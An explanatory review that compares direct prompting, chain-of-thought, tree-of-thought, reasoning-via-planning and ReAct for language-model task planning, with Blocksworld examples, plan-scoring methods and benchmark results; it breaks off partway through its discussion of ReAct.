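# Direct prompting, chain-of-thought, tree-of-thought, reasoning-via-planning and ReAct compared for task planning with language models

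## What does it mean for a language model to plan, and how is a plan scored?

In artificial intelligence, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a stated goal. For decades, planning programs were search algorithms that worked on a formal description of the problem. With a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, a person can instead describe the situation and the goal in ordinary language, and the model writes out the steps. *PlanGenLLMs* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems that work this way for web navigation, travel planning and database queries.

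Five ways of asking a language model for a plan recur in the research. Direct prompting asks only for the plan. Chain-of-thought has the model reason in words before it writes the plan. Tree-of-thought has the model draft several partial plans, judge them and extend the best. Reasoning-via-planning uses a more computationally intensive search, Monte Carlo tree search, in which the model proposes actions and predicts their effects. ReAct has the model cycle through a written thought, an action and an observation until the task is done. To compare these methods, we need to define a plan and have a way to tell good plans from bad ones, though judging plans is harder than it looks.

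### The planning problem

A planning problem has an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. The state is a list of facts that currently hold. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the action, and effects, which are facts that it makes true or false. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) represents the problem as a triple ⟨D, I, G⟩, where D is the domain (the facts that can vary, plus the actions), I is the initial state and G is the goal. A plan solves the problem if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end.

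Such problems are usually written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (*PDDL*, 1998) developed for a planning competition. A PDDL file describes what they called the "physics" of a domain, meaning its facts and actions, and deliberately leaves out advice on how to solve problems in it.

The standard toy domain is Blocksworld. A hand moves blocks around a table, one at a time, using four actions: pick up a block from the table, put a block down on the table, unstack a block from another block, and stack a block on another block. The hand can lift a block only if the hand is empty and the block is clear, which means that nothing sits on top of it. Here is a small problem that will come back often:

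```
start          goal

                A
C               B
A   B           C
```

C starts on A, with A and B on the table. The goal has two parts, A on B and B on C. Six actions reach it:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put down C.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

No shorter plan exists, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions.

This puzzle is nearly trivial for a person, but a planner that works through the two parts of the goal in the order they appear takes a detour. To get A on B, it unstacks C, puts C down, picks up A and stacks A on B. All four actions are legal, and the first part of the goal now holds. To put B on C, the planner must then take A off again, and the full plan comes to ten actions. Starting with B on C is just as bad, because C is still on A and A ends up under two blocks. Sussman described this problem in a 1970s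 doctoral thesis, *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition*, when many planning programs finished one part of a goal before starting the next. The six-action plan avoids the problem by interleaving the two parts. It clears A, stacks B on C, and only then stacks A on B.

Judging partial plans by how much of the goal they have achieved can favor the wrong one. After the four actions that put A on B, half of the goal holds, but six actions remain, as many as at the start. After the first two actions of the good plan, none of the goal holds, but only four actions remain.

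Blocksworld also has a simple method that solves every problem: put all the blocks on the table, then build the stacks from the bottom up. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, point out that the resulting plan is at most twice as long as the shortest one. In the example above, it happens to be the shortest. So when a model fails at Blocksworld, the reason is not that the domain is hard.

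### Putting the problem to a language model

A language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and continues it. Valmeekam and colleagues use templates to generate their prompts from PDDL. Each prompt describes the actions and restrictions in plain English, shows one solved problem, gives a new initial state and goal, and ends with "My plan is as follows:". The solved problem is a few-shot example for the model to imitate. Among other things, it shows the layout, one action per line, so that a program can turn the model's answer back into PDDL and check it. If the program cannot find a plan in the answer, the answer counts as wrong.

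A reasoning trace is any text the model writes while working out its plan that is not part of the plan itself, such as "C is in the way, so C has to come off first". Few-shot examples can also contain traces. The scores below depend only on the plan, so a good trace does not raise the score of a flawed plan.

In this literature, "planning" therefore describes a language model's output, not what happens inside the model. Valmeekam and colleagues worry that, on everyday tasks, it is hard to tell whether a model is working out a plan or recalling one from its training text. Their benchmark, PlanBench, sets problems in Blocksworld and a package-delivery domain, then repeats them with the same logic but with misleading words or random strings in place of the usual names. A conventional planner would produce identical results on the disguised problems, as *LASP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024)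 notes, so a drop in a language model's score suggests that it was relying on the familiar words.

Language models are useful for planning because conventional planners need somebody to write the domain and the problem in PDDL first, and people who want to map a flood or book a trip don't do that. Once a problem is in PDDL, conventional planners are extremely good at solving it. Stechly and colleagues mention that sound planners such as Fast Downward solve all of their test problems. Stacking blocks therefore doesn't require a language model, but Blocksworld is a useful test because a program can check the answers.

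### When the actions are tool calls

Most practical interest lies in tool workflows, where each action runs a piece of software and the plan has to be in a format that another program can read. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *DisasterBench*, built 233 such tasks around 26 tools for disaster response. One of their workflows predicts rainfall, converts the prediction to another data format and then predicts flood depth. In JSON, a common text format for labelled data, a simplified version with an invented file name looks like this:

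```json
[
  {"step": 0,
   "agent": "Precipitation_Nowcasting",
   "inputs": {"radar": "storm_radar.npy"},
   "outputs": ["PredictedPrecipitation"],
   "dependency": [-1]},
  {"step": 1,
   "agent": "precipitation_data_convert_tool",
   "inputs": {"rain": "<GENERATED>-0-PredictedPrecipitation"},
   "outputs": ["ConvertedPrecipitationData"],
   "dependency": [0]},
  {"step": 2,
   "agent": "Flood_depth_prediction",
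   "inputs": {"rain": "<GENERATED>-1-ConvertedPrecipitationData"},
   "outputs": ["PredictedWaterDepths"],
   "dependency": [1]}
]
```

This is a structured plan, with states, preconditions and effects like those in the Blocksworld plan. The state is roughly the set of files that exist so far. A tool's precondition is that its input exists in the right format, and its effect is a new file. The plan includes a conversion step because the flood tool accepts only converted data, much as the hand in Blocksworld can pick up only clear blocks.

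The format also requires the model to name the parameters of every step. The inputs of steps 1 and 2 are files that do not exist yet when the model writes the plan, so it has to refer to them by the number of the step that will produce them and the exact name of the output. If it writes 0 instead of 1 in the last step, the flood tool receives unconverted data, even though the model chose the right tools in the right order. Chen and colleagues show how much of the difficulty lies in filling in the parameters. They gave a program the correct sequence of tools for every task and had it choose the parameters at random, and it got none of the 233 plans right.

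### How to score a plan

The weakest requirement for a plan is that it can be executed. *m&m's* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of tasks that combine image, text and audio tools, reports a pass rate, which is the share of plans that execute without an error. The paper notes that this measures executability, not correctness. In the blocks example, a plan consisting only of "unstack C from A" can be executed but does not reach the goal. Conversely, Wei and colleagues observe that a plan can be right in outline but useless to a robot because its steps are too general to carry out.

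Validity is the score to trust where a program can check it, and the usual checker is VAL. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) defines a plan as executable if each action's preconditions hold in the state that the earlier actions produced, and as valid if it is executable and its final state satisfies the goal. VAL starts from the initial state, takes the actions in order, checks the preconditions of each and updates the facts. If a plan begins with "pick up A", VAL stops at the first action because C is on A. The four actions that put A on B can all be executed, but VAL then reports that B is not on C. VAL accepts any valid plan, even if it differs from the one the problem's designer had in mind.

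A valid plan can still be inefficient. The ten-action detour is as valid as the six-action plan, so Valmeekam and colleagues test separately for finding an optimal plan. A more serious limitation is that VAL can't check a plan until someone has formally described the domain and the goal. Howey and colleagues themselves list goals that no planning language can express, including political, ambiguous and secret ones.

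Tool benchmarks often use exact match, which compares the model's plan with a single reference plan. In Chen and colleagues' version, a predicted plan with steps ŝ₁, ŝ₂, … is compared with a reference plan with steps s₁, s₂, …. It scores 1 if both plans have the same number of steps and ŝₜ = sₜ for every step t, and 0 otherwise. Two steps are equal only if their tools, inputs, outputs and dependencies all match. The argument for this strictness, given above, is that a single wrong reference within a plan can send the wrong file to every later tool. Chen and colleagues also report softer scores for whether the plan has the right tools, the right tools and parameters, or the right tools and dependencies.

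But many problems have more than one correct plan. In an example from Valmeekam and colleagues, the goal is to put an orange block on a red one. A yellow block sits on the orange block, and the red block sits on a blue one. The reference plan takes four actions to move the yellow block out of the way and put the orange block on the red block where it stands. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, first moved the red block to the table as well, for a total of six actions. This plan is wasteful but works, so the benchmark counted it as a success, while exact match would have scored it zero.

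Chen and colleagues partly address this. Experts checked that each task description corresponds to one workflow, and the direct prompt tells the model to use the minimum set of tools. These measures reduce the number of valid alternatives but probably don't eliminate them. In 32 of the 233 tasks, the workflow branches, so that several tools read the same earlier output. Two detectors that examine the same satellite image can run in either order, yet exact match accepts only the order in the reference. Ma and colleagues generated alternative plans to address this problem. For a task whose reference plan classifies an image and then generates text, they found three other tools that could replace the classifier. An exact-match score is best read as a lower bound on the share of workable plans, because it excludes an unknown number that differ from the reference but would also work.

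The last kind of score measures the outcome of carrying out the plan rather than the plan's text. ALFWorld is a simulated household in which a model types commands such as "open a cabinet", reads descriptions of what it sees, and tries to complete chores such as putting a pan on the dining table. Li and colleagues describe two scores from ALFRED, the visual simulator behind it. Task success is 1 if the objects end up in the right place and condition, and 0 otherwise. Goal-condition success is the fraction of the requirements that are met at the end.

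This is closest to what a user wants, and it allows for alternative plans. But a run that searches every cupboard twice can score the same as a direct one. Failures are also hard to diagnose. Ma and colleagues criticize benchmarks without reference plans for not separating bad plans from tools that malfunction while carrying out good ones. The fractional score also has the problem shown in the blocks example, where putting A on B earns half marks without getting any closer to the goal.

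### Why long plans go wrong

One bad step is often enough to ruin a plan, so longer plans are more likely to fail. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets a six-step plan right with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53%. At 99% per step, the probability rises to about 94%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ask how long a task can get before the chance of success falls below some level s. If each step succeeds with probability p, then t steps succeed with probability pᵗ, so the limit is roughly ln(s) / ln(p) steps. For a 50% chance of success, that is about 7 steps at 90% accuracy per step and about 69 at 99%. A prompting strategy that slightly changes per-step accuracy can therefore greatly improve or worsen results on long plans.

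The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that the model never recovers from a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption and found it too optimistic. They gave models a dictionary that assigns numbers to short words. Each turn, they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning, since each turn supplied the next step. Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, was nearly perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors. The researchers then edited the conversation to vary the number of mistakes in the model's earlier answers. The more mistakes there were, the worse the model did at turn 100. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not show this effect.

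That experiment measures execution, which the paper explicitly distinguishes from planning. Planning decides which steps to take, and execution carries them out. Still, a model writing a plan line by line also continues from its own earlier lines, so a wrong third line may well make a wrong fourth line more likely, though this is a guess.

The second assumption is at least sometimes too harsh. In Blocksworld every move can be reversed, so a planner that has put A on B too early can take it off again if it detects the mistake.

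### The whole plan in advance, or one action at a time

A model can write all six actions before any block moves, or it can choose one action, see what happens, and choose the next. Ma and colleagues call these multi-step and step-by-step planning, and they compared them on ten models. Every model chose its tools better when asked for the whole plan at once. The gap reached 21.8 points for GPT-3.5 and was smaller for the larger models. Step-by-step planning did worse because the models tended to stop as soon as they received a message that the last step had succeeded, whether or not they had finished what the user asked for.

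These are models from 2024 and earlier, tested on tasks of at most three tools, in a setting where a planner can foresee most of what happens. In ALFWorld, by contrast, a cup might be in the cabinet, the drawer or the fridge, so a model cannot write down the right sequence of actions in advance and has to look before it decides. Wei and colleagues distinguish open-loop systems, which get no feedback, from closed-loop systems, which revise the plan when feedback shows that it cannot work.

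This matters when comparing the five strategies. Direct prompting and chain-of-thought normally produce the whole plan at once, while ReAct in a live environment picks one action at a time and reads the result. If ReAct beats direct prompting in ALFWorld, the reason may be its written thoughts, or just that the model could see where the cup was before choosing its next action.

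## Does reasoning in words before the plan make the plan better?

Direct prompting and chain-of-thought are the easiest pair to compare because with both, the model writes the whole plan before execution begins. Ideally, the only difference is that chain-of-thought adds a reasoning trace. The evidence suggests that this trace helps the model keep track of what each action requires and changes. It helps less with finding the actions that lead to the goal, unless the prompt also demonstrates a method for that kind of problem.

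### The two prompts

In direct prompting, the model reads the problem and writes the plan without first writing out any reasoning. A zero-shot prompt contains only the rules, the starting state and the goal. A few-shot prompt adds some solved problems, also without reasoning. For the three-block problem, where C starts on A and the goal is A on B on C, a correct answer is just the six-action plan, from "unstack C from A" to "stack A on B".

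Few-shot chain-of-thought prompting adds reasoning to the examples in the prompt. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, inserted a few sentences of it between each example problem and its answer. The model imitates this layout, so it also reasons before it answers. The paper mostly tested arithmetic, but one of its tasks was planning for a robot. In one example, a person asks for something that isn't a fruit. The reasoning leads to an energy bar, and the plan is to find the bar, pick it up, find the person and put it down. Adding reasoning to the examples improved results on this task as well.

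Zero-shot chain-of-thought needs no examples. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) reports large gains on arithmetic and logic puzzles from adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer. On the blocks problem, a model might respond like this (an invented response):

```
A has to end up on B, and B on C, so C is the bottom
block. C is on top of A now, so it has to come off first.
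Then B can go on C, and A can go on B.
```

Plan:
unstack C from A
put down C
pick up B
stack B on C
pick up A
stack A on B
```

If the trace had begun with "First, get A onto B", the model would probably have written the ten-action detour instead.

Few-shot examples allow much stricter traces. In one prompt from Stechly and colleagues, the examples give the full state before and after every action. In that layout, the first step of the blocks plan looks roughly like this:

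```
Current state: C is on A. A and B are on the table.
  B and C are clear. The hand is empty.
Action: unstack C from A
Reason: C is clear, C is on A, and the hand is empty.
Resulting state: the hand holds C. A and B are on the
  table and clear.
```

The other five actions follow in the same way, so here the trace runs between the actions instead of ahead of them.

Many experiments that add a reasoning trace also change something else. The chain-of-thought prompt that Chen and colleagues used for disaster workflows includes two solved examples, which their direct prompt lacks, so any difference in scores could come from the examples. Comparing direct prompting with zero-shot chain-of-thought avoids this problem. Two travel-itinerary benchmarks, *TripTailor* (2025) and *TravelEval* (2026), include both conditions. *TripTailor* also gives the model its search results in advance, to measure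 planning rather than search.

### Why writing should help

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the model passes the text through a fixed number of layers. The calculations within a layer run in parallel, so the number of calculations that can build on one another is limited by the number of layers, however long the problem is. The model can get around this limit by writing down an intermediate result, because it can then use that result as input on the next pass.

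In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a formal version of this idea for transformers with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision. If such a transformer has to answer at once, it can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve in a fixed number of layers. If it can write T tokens first, it can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can, provided its internal vectors grow slightly with input length.

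A transformer still can't solve problems outside AC⁰ if the number of reasoning tokens it writes grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If that number grows in proportion to the input length, the transformer can track an arbitrarily long series of shuffles of five objects, which is impossible in AC⁰.

Following shuffles is like following a Blocksworld plan. Each action rearranges the blocks, and whether the tenth action is legal depends on the previous nine. A written line such as "C is on the table and A is clear" saves the model from working out the arrangement again. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) describes intermediate tokens as "a kind of recurrent state" for this reason. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that even a one-layer transformer can learn to track state this way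 through ordinary training. How well the skill carries over to longer sequences depends on the mathematical structure of the actions.

These theorems concern what a transformer could do with the right settings, and they don't guarantee that a given prompt will make a given model do it. Direct prompting gets some of this benefit too, because a plan is itself written text. By the time the model writes "pick up A", it can read its first four actions and work out where the blocks are. But it has no written record of the state, and it can't reason in words before the first action.

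Extra tokens alone don't seem to improve accuracy. Wei, Wang and colleagues had models write a row of dots instead of reasoning, or give the reasoning after the answer, and in both cases accuracy on math word problems stayed about the same as with direct prompting. Reasoning before the answer helped only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than with direct prompting.

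*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) counts planning among the inherently sequential problems, but warns that recording every small change of state in text may waste computation and fill up the model's context window.

### Teaching a model to stack blocks

In 2024, Stechly and colleagues tested how closely the reasoning in a prompt has to match the problem. They compared five chain-of-thought prompts, from the most general to the most specific:

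- **Zero-shot:** "let's think step by step", which works with any problem.
- **Progression proof:** the strict layout above, with the full state before and after every action. It works with any domain written in PDDL.
- **Universal algorithm:** the simple method described earlier, which starts by putting every block on the table. It works with any Blocksworld problem.
- **Stacking prompt:** find the bottom block and build upward. It works only if every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack.
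- **Lexicographic prompt:** the same, but only for stacks in alphabetical order.

The stacking prompt targets what the paper calls table-to-stack problems, which are among the easiest planning problems. The running example becomes one after its first two actions, when C is on the table and only the stack is left to build.

The researchers then tested every prompt except the last on the same 261 table-to-stack problems, with direct prompts for comparison. A program checked whether each plan was valid.

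| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, no examples | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Direct, general Blocksworld examples | 6.1% | 13.7% | 16.4% |
| Progression proof | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Universal algorithm | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Direct, table-to-stack examples | 8.8% | 18.0% | 15.7% |
| Stacking prompt | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

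Surprisingly, the progression proof barely helped the two GPT-4 models and made Claude 3 Opus much worse than direct prompting with general examples, even though it records the state at every step, as the theory recommends. The universal algorithm demonstrates a way to choose which block to move next, which a record of the state does not, and it helped all three models a lot.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models were matching patterns in the examples rather than learning a general procedure. They write that only the most specific prompt came close to the 59.3%. Their own table doesn't support that very well. GPT-4 got 51.3% with the universal algorithm, an improvement about 86% as large as the one from the narrower stacking prompt. Claude 3 Opus did better with the universal algorithm than with the stacking prompt. If the models could only copy close matches, the stacking prompt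 should have been clearly better, but it was only modestly better for two of the three models.

Their better evidence is that accuracy dropped steeply as the stacks got taller, whichever prompt the model had. The examples showed stacks of two or three blocks, and the test problems went up to 20. A person who understood the method could apply it to the taller stacks too.

But a drop in accuracy on taller stacks doesn't prove that the model failed to learn the method. Building a 20-block stack takes 38 actions. A model that followed the right procedure but got 2% of its actions wrong would solve about 92% of three-block problems and only 46% of 20-block problems.

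The researchers anticipate this objection with an arithmetic test. They gave five models all 118 sums, differences, products and quotients of two single digits that come to a single digit, and every model got every one right. GPT-4 Turbo still failed on long expressions made of these same operations, so they argue that accumulated slips can't explain the failures. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that a model is as reliable on the 25th step of a long calculation as on an isolated problem. Sinha and colleagues found that this is often false, even when every step is trivial.

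In other tests, chain-of-thought helped more. On a puzzle about whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips, zero-shot chain-of-thought raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy from 56% to 96%, and guessing would get 50%. With worked examples of at most a few flips, accuracy stayed above 90% until the problems reached 31 steps. The model was less successful at joining the last letters of a list of words. On long lists, its accuracy fell to that of direct prompting, although it still tended to write the right letters but in the wrong order or number.

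Sampling several traces and taking a vote, a method called self-consistency, didn't help much either. Stechly and colleagues sampled five answers per problem and kept the most common plan. With the stacking prompt, GPT-4 Turbo fell from 40.6% to 24.5%, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 24.5% to 26.4%. Voting suits questions with a single short answer better than it suits plans. Most problems here produced five different plans, so there was no majority and the program picked one at random.

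### More examples instead of more reasoning

Another objection to hand-written reasoning is the human effort it takes. Solved planning problems take almost no human effort, because a conventional planner can generate thousands of them. In *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Bohnet, Nova and colleagues (2024) filled prompts with up to hundreds of solved problems, without any reasoning.

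On Blocksworld problems with three to seven blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 35% with one example to 48% with 40, after which more examples didn't help. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy rose from nearly zero to 43% with 200 examples. Adding examples can therefore produce some of the improvement that people often credit to reasoning, and an experiment that adds both at once doesn't show how much each contributed.

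Bohnet and colleagues explicitly disagree with Stechly and colleagues about generalization. With 70 examples of three to seven blocks in the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 46.3% of new problems of that size and 36.3% of problems with eight or nine blocks. Examples with eight or nine blocks helped less, even on problems of that size, where the model solved only 18.4%.

This is real generalization, but only to problems slightly larger than the examples. Stechly and colleagues tested a jump from three blocks to as many as 20. When Bohnet's team tried a similar jump, its result was closer to Stechly's. A smaller Gemini model trained on problems with three to seven blocks solved 96% of new problems in that range but only 34% of those with eight to 20 blocks. The two studies also tested different things, since the examples and training plans in Bohnet's study contain no reasoning traces. That paper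 uses "chain-of-thought" to mean tree search and debates between copies of a model.

Superficial changes to the prompt can affect results as much as adding a reasoning trace. With one example in the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 30% of three-block problems from PlanBench when they were written in English and 60% when they were written in PDDL. A gap of a few points between direct prompting and chain-of-thought, measured with a single prompt, is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

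### Legal plans that miss the goal

None of the scores so far give credit for a plan that is legal throughout but stops one block short of the goal. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, Huang, Cohn and Lipovetzky (2025) suspected that this strict scoring missed progress, so they measured executability as well as validity.

They trained Qwen2-7B, a small open model, rather than prompting a finished one. The training data had 4,000 problems from each of eight domains, with plans of 3 to 16 actions. Some versions of the model also learned to write traces. In a state trace, the model writes an action's preconditions before the action and its effects after it. In a goal trace, it repeats the goal before each action and estimates how many steps remain.

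The researchers then tested the models on longer problems, with plans of 17 to 32 actions, and on two domains that they had left out of the training. These are the results in the 2024 preprint of the paper:

| Trace | Longer plans: executable | Longer plans: valid | New domains: executable | New domains: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 35.0% | 75.5% | 0% |
| State | 43.0% | 29.5% | 100% | 0% |
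| Goal | 18.7% | 12.1% | 53.4% | 5.5% |
| Both | 39.3% | 23.8% | 90.8% | 0% |

With the state trace, every plan in the new domains was legal, but none reached the goal. A plan can obey every rule and still make no progress, for example by repeatedly picking up a block and putting it down. Writing out preconditions and effects evidently helped the model follow unfamiliar rules, but illegal actions weren't what kept it from reaching the goal.

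According to the published abstract, chain-of-thought mainly improves "local coherence" and thereby executability. In these figures, that is true only of the new domains. On longer plans, traces made both scores worse, especially the goal trace. The researchers noticed that the model tended to predict step counts it had seen in training, which were too small for the number of steps remaining in the longer problems. They also write that the goal trace brought no improvement, although it produced the only valid plans in the new domains.

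To test whether length was the problem, they gave the models the first 15 correct actions of each longer plan, so that the rest was no longer than a training plan. The share of valid plans from the model with both traces rose from 23.8% to 54.2%, which moved it from last place to first among the versions compared. The traces seem to help when a problem is about as long as the ones the model learned from. It is unclear how far this applies to prompting, because a small model trained to fill in a fixed template may react to length very differently from a large one that reasons freely.

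### Two planning abilities

A newer study helps explain why a trace can make actions legal without making plans work. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, didn't ask models for whole plans. They used ACPBench-Hard, a benchmark that breaks planning into eight kinds of question, with 130 questions of each kind. The main ones are easy to picture with the three blocks:

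- **Applicability:** which actions are possible now? At the start, the hand can unstack C or pick up B.
- **Progression:** what does an action change? Unstacking C makes A clear and leaves the hand full.
- **Validation:** which step of a given plan is the first that fails?
- **Reachability:** which fact can never become true? A block can never sit on itself, for example.
- **Action reachability:** which action can never become possible?
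- **Landmarks:** what has to become true at some point in every successful plan? Here, A has to become clear.

In the other two kinds, models have to give a good next action or find unnecessary steps in a plan. Models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list, and a program checks them.

The researchers tested open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families under three conditions. The examples showed only answers in the direct condition and included reasoning in the chain-of-thought condition. In the scratchpad condition, the model worked inside a coding agent and kept notes in files, including lists of visited states and dead ends.

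They then used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to test whether a single planning ability could explain which answers were right and wrong. The method gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer is σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and it rises toward 100% as ability exceeds difficulty.

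The version that fitted best has two abilities, and multiplies the chances:

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Because the two chances are multiplied, a strength can't make up for a weakness. Suppose a model's first ability is 2 points above what a question requires and its second is 2 points below. The chances are 88% and 12%, so the model answers correctly about 10% of the time. Improving the first ability can never raise that figure above 12%. If the strength and weakness were added instead, the model would have a 50% chance.

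The researchers call the first ability operational reasoning, because applicability, progression and validation questions depend on it most. They call the second structural enumeration, because reachability and landmark questions depend on it most. Both kinds of question require some knowledge of all the states that the actions could ever produce.

Chain-of-thought was associated with an increase of 1.81 in the first ability and a decrease of 0.39 in the second. For a model that starts with a 50% chance on each part, these changes would raise its chance on the first part to about 86% and lower its chance on the second to about 40%. Larger models were also much stronger in the first ability but barely stronger in the second.

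Writing a reasoning trace first raised Qwen3.5-27B's overall accuracy from 47.8% with direct prompting to 62.0% with chain-of-thought and 53.6% with the scratchpad. But chain-of-thought accuracy ranged from 99% on the quarter of questions that required the least structural enumeration to 5.5% on the quarter that required the most.

The 14-point gain can't be attributed to chain-of-thought prompting alone, because the chain-of-thought condition also turned on the models' thinking mode, which uses long reasoning that they learned in training. For most of the models it also used different sampling settings, and it added a separate turn for extracting the answer. Most of the gain may come from the trained reasoning. The lack of improvement in the second ability is more striking because this intervention was much stronger than chain-of-thought prompting alone.

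The two abilities are also estimates, and the evidence for exactly two is moderate. In a comparison of statistical models across 27 combinations of language model and condition, the two-ability formula predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly, against 84.7% for a single ability. Individual tasks don't divide neatly between the two abilities either. With chain-of-thought, Qwen3.5-27B answered 56.9% of reachability questions correctly but only 39.2% of applicability questions, even though traces are supposed to help with applicability. Listing every possible action is hard on both scales.

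Still, the pattern agrees with the earlier results. Stechly's progression proof requires detailed operational reasoning but does little to improve the plan, while the universal algorithm gives the model a procedure to follow, so it doesn't have to search. The state trace in the 2025 study made plans legal but didn't make them reach the goal. That study isn't entirely independent support, because Sukai Huang is the first author of both it and the 2026 study.

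One possible explanation is that a trace brings out information the model already has. To look for such information, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the Qwen3.5 models' internal activations to tell whether a proposed answer was valid. The probe was right 66% of the time, while the models' own verdicts on the same answers were right 50% of the time. In 32% of all cases, the probe was right and the model was wrong.

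The gap was largest for progression questions, where the probe reached 88%. It reached only about 58% for landmarks and action reachability, so there was less information for a reasoning trace to draw out. The comparison favours the probe, though, because it learns from labelled answers. Its accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model could use it.

Asking for the missing kind of reasoning didn't reliably help. A prompt that told models to think about landmarks and reachability improved most of the Qwen models on those questions but made all three Gemma models worse. Having Qwen3.5-27B write a program to list the reachable states lowered its accuracy on reachability questions from 56.9% to 35.4%, mostly because the programs described the problem incorrectly or listed the wrong states.

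When the researchers instead supplied a complete and correct list of reachable facts, accuracy rose to 70.0%. With a partial list, accuracy was 36.9%, lower than with no list. The complete list didn't help with landmarks, where accuracy was 52.3% with it and 53.8% with ordinary chain-of-thought, so missing information can't be the whole problem there.

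## Does alternating reasoning with action help?

In the last experiment of the previous section, a model answered more questions correctly when it received a complete list of facts than when it had to work them out. ReAct gives a model outside facts throughout a task, because the model sees the result of each action before it chooses the next one. This tends to work better than writing the whole plan in advance. Most of the improvement seems to come from seeing these results, while the written thoughts help some models and harm others.

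### The loop

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, start from an agent that acts in some environment, such as a simulated house. At step t, the agent has a context cₜ, which is the record of everything that has happened so far:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Each o is an observation and each a is an action. The language model reads this record and writes the next action. ReAct enlarges the set of available actions from A to A ∪ L, where L contains every possible piece of text. A thought is an action from L. It doesn't change the house or produce an observation, but it becomes part of the record, so the model can read it at every later step.

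The model learns the format from few-shot examples, in which a person has solved similar tasks and typed some thoughts between the actions. Here is an invented run in which the task is to put a cup on the dining table:

| Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| I need to find a cup, then put it on the table. Cups are usually in a cabinet or the fridge, so I'll start with the cabinet. | Open the cabinet | It contains a plate and a bowl. |
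| | Open the fridge | It contains an apple and a cup. |
| I've found a cup. Next, I need to take it. | Take the cup | You are holding the cup. |
| | Put the cup on the dining table | The cup is on the dining table. |

The model writes the thoughts and actions, and the simulator returns the observations. Household tasks can take more than 50 actions, so Yao and colleagues let the model decide when to write a thought, and some steps have none. The model uses these thoughts to break the goal into parts, track which parts are done, choose the next part, and guess where an object is likely to be. For question answering, where runs are short, Yao and colleagues' examples have a thought before every action.

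### Who writes the observations?

The name ReAct covers two different procedures. In the one above, a real or simulated environment returns an observation after each action. The other can be used for tasks that require only a finished plan, where no tools run while the model writes. The model writes a thought, an action and the observation it predicts, then continues as if that observation were real.

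Only an environment can bring in new information. Suppose that W is the unknown state of the house, c is the record so far, and ô is an observation that the model wrote. The model produced ô from c alone, perhaps with some randomness in the sampling, so:

P(W | c, ô) = P(W | c)

In other words, writing "the fridge contains a cup" doesn't make it any more likely that there is a cup in the fridge.

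Invented observations can still be useful as notes. In Blocksworld, the prompt already contains everything needed to predict the result of an action, so a model could write correct observations. This is chain-of-thought in a different format, and it resembles the progression proof from the previous section. However, nothing corrects the model's mistakes. If the model tries to pick up A while C is on top of it, a simulator would reject the action, but a model that writes its own observations may write "You are holding A" and base the rest of the plan on that.

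Yao and colleagues saw a similar difference on questions that require combining several Wikipedia passages. With chain-of-thought, the model had to recall facts from memory, while with ReAct it could search Wikipedia. In the 50 wrong answers they read from each method, made-up facts or reasoning explained 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of the ReAct failures. But reasoning errors explained 47% of the ReAct failures, compared with 16% for chain-of-thought, partly because the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. Another 23% of the ReAct failures came from searches that returned nothing useful. Overall, ReAct scored 27.4% on these questions and chain-of-thought 29.4%. ReAct scored higher on checking whether claims were true, with 60.9% against 56.3%.

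So it is worth checking where the observations came from when a study reports a ReAct score, as the disaster-workflow comparison in a later section does.

### The original results

Yao and colleagues tested whether ReAct's thoughts help by comparing it with Act, a version that used the same solved examples with only the thoughts deleted. They ran both in ALFWorld, the text-based household, using PaLM-540B, a large Google model from 2022. Both versions received real observations, so any difference in performance should come from the thoughts.

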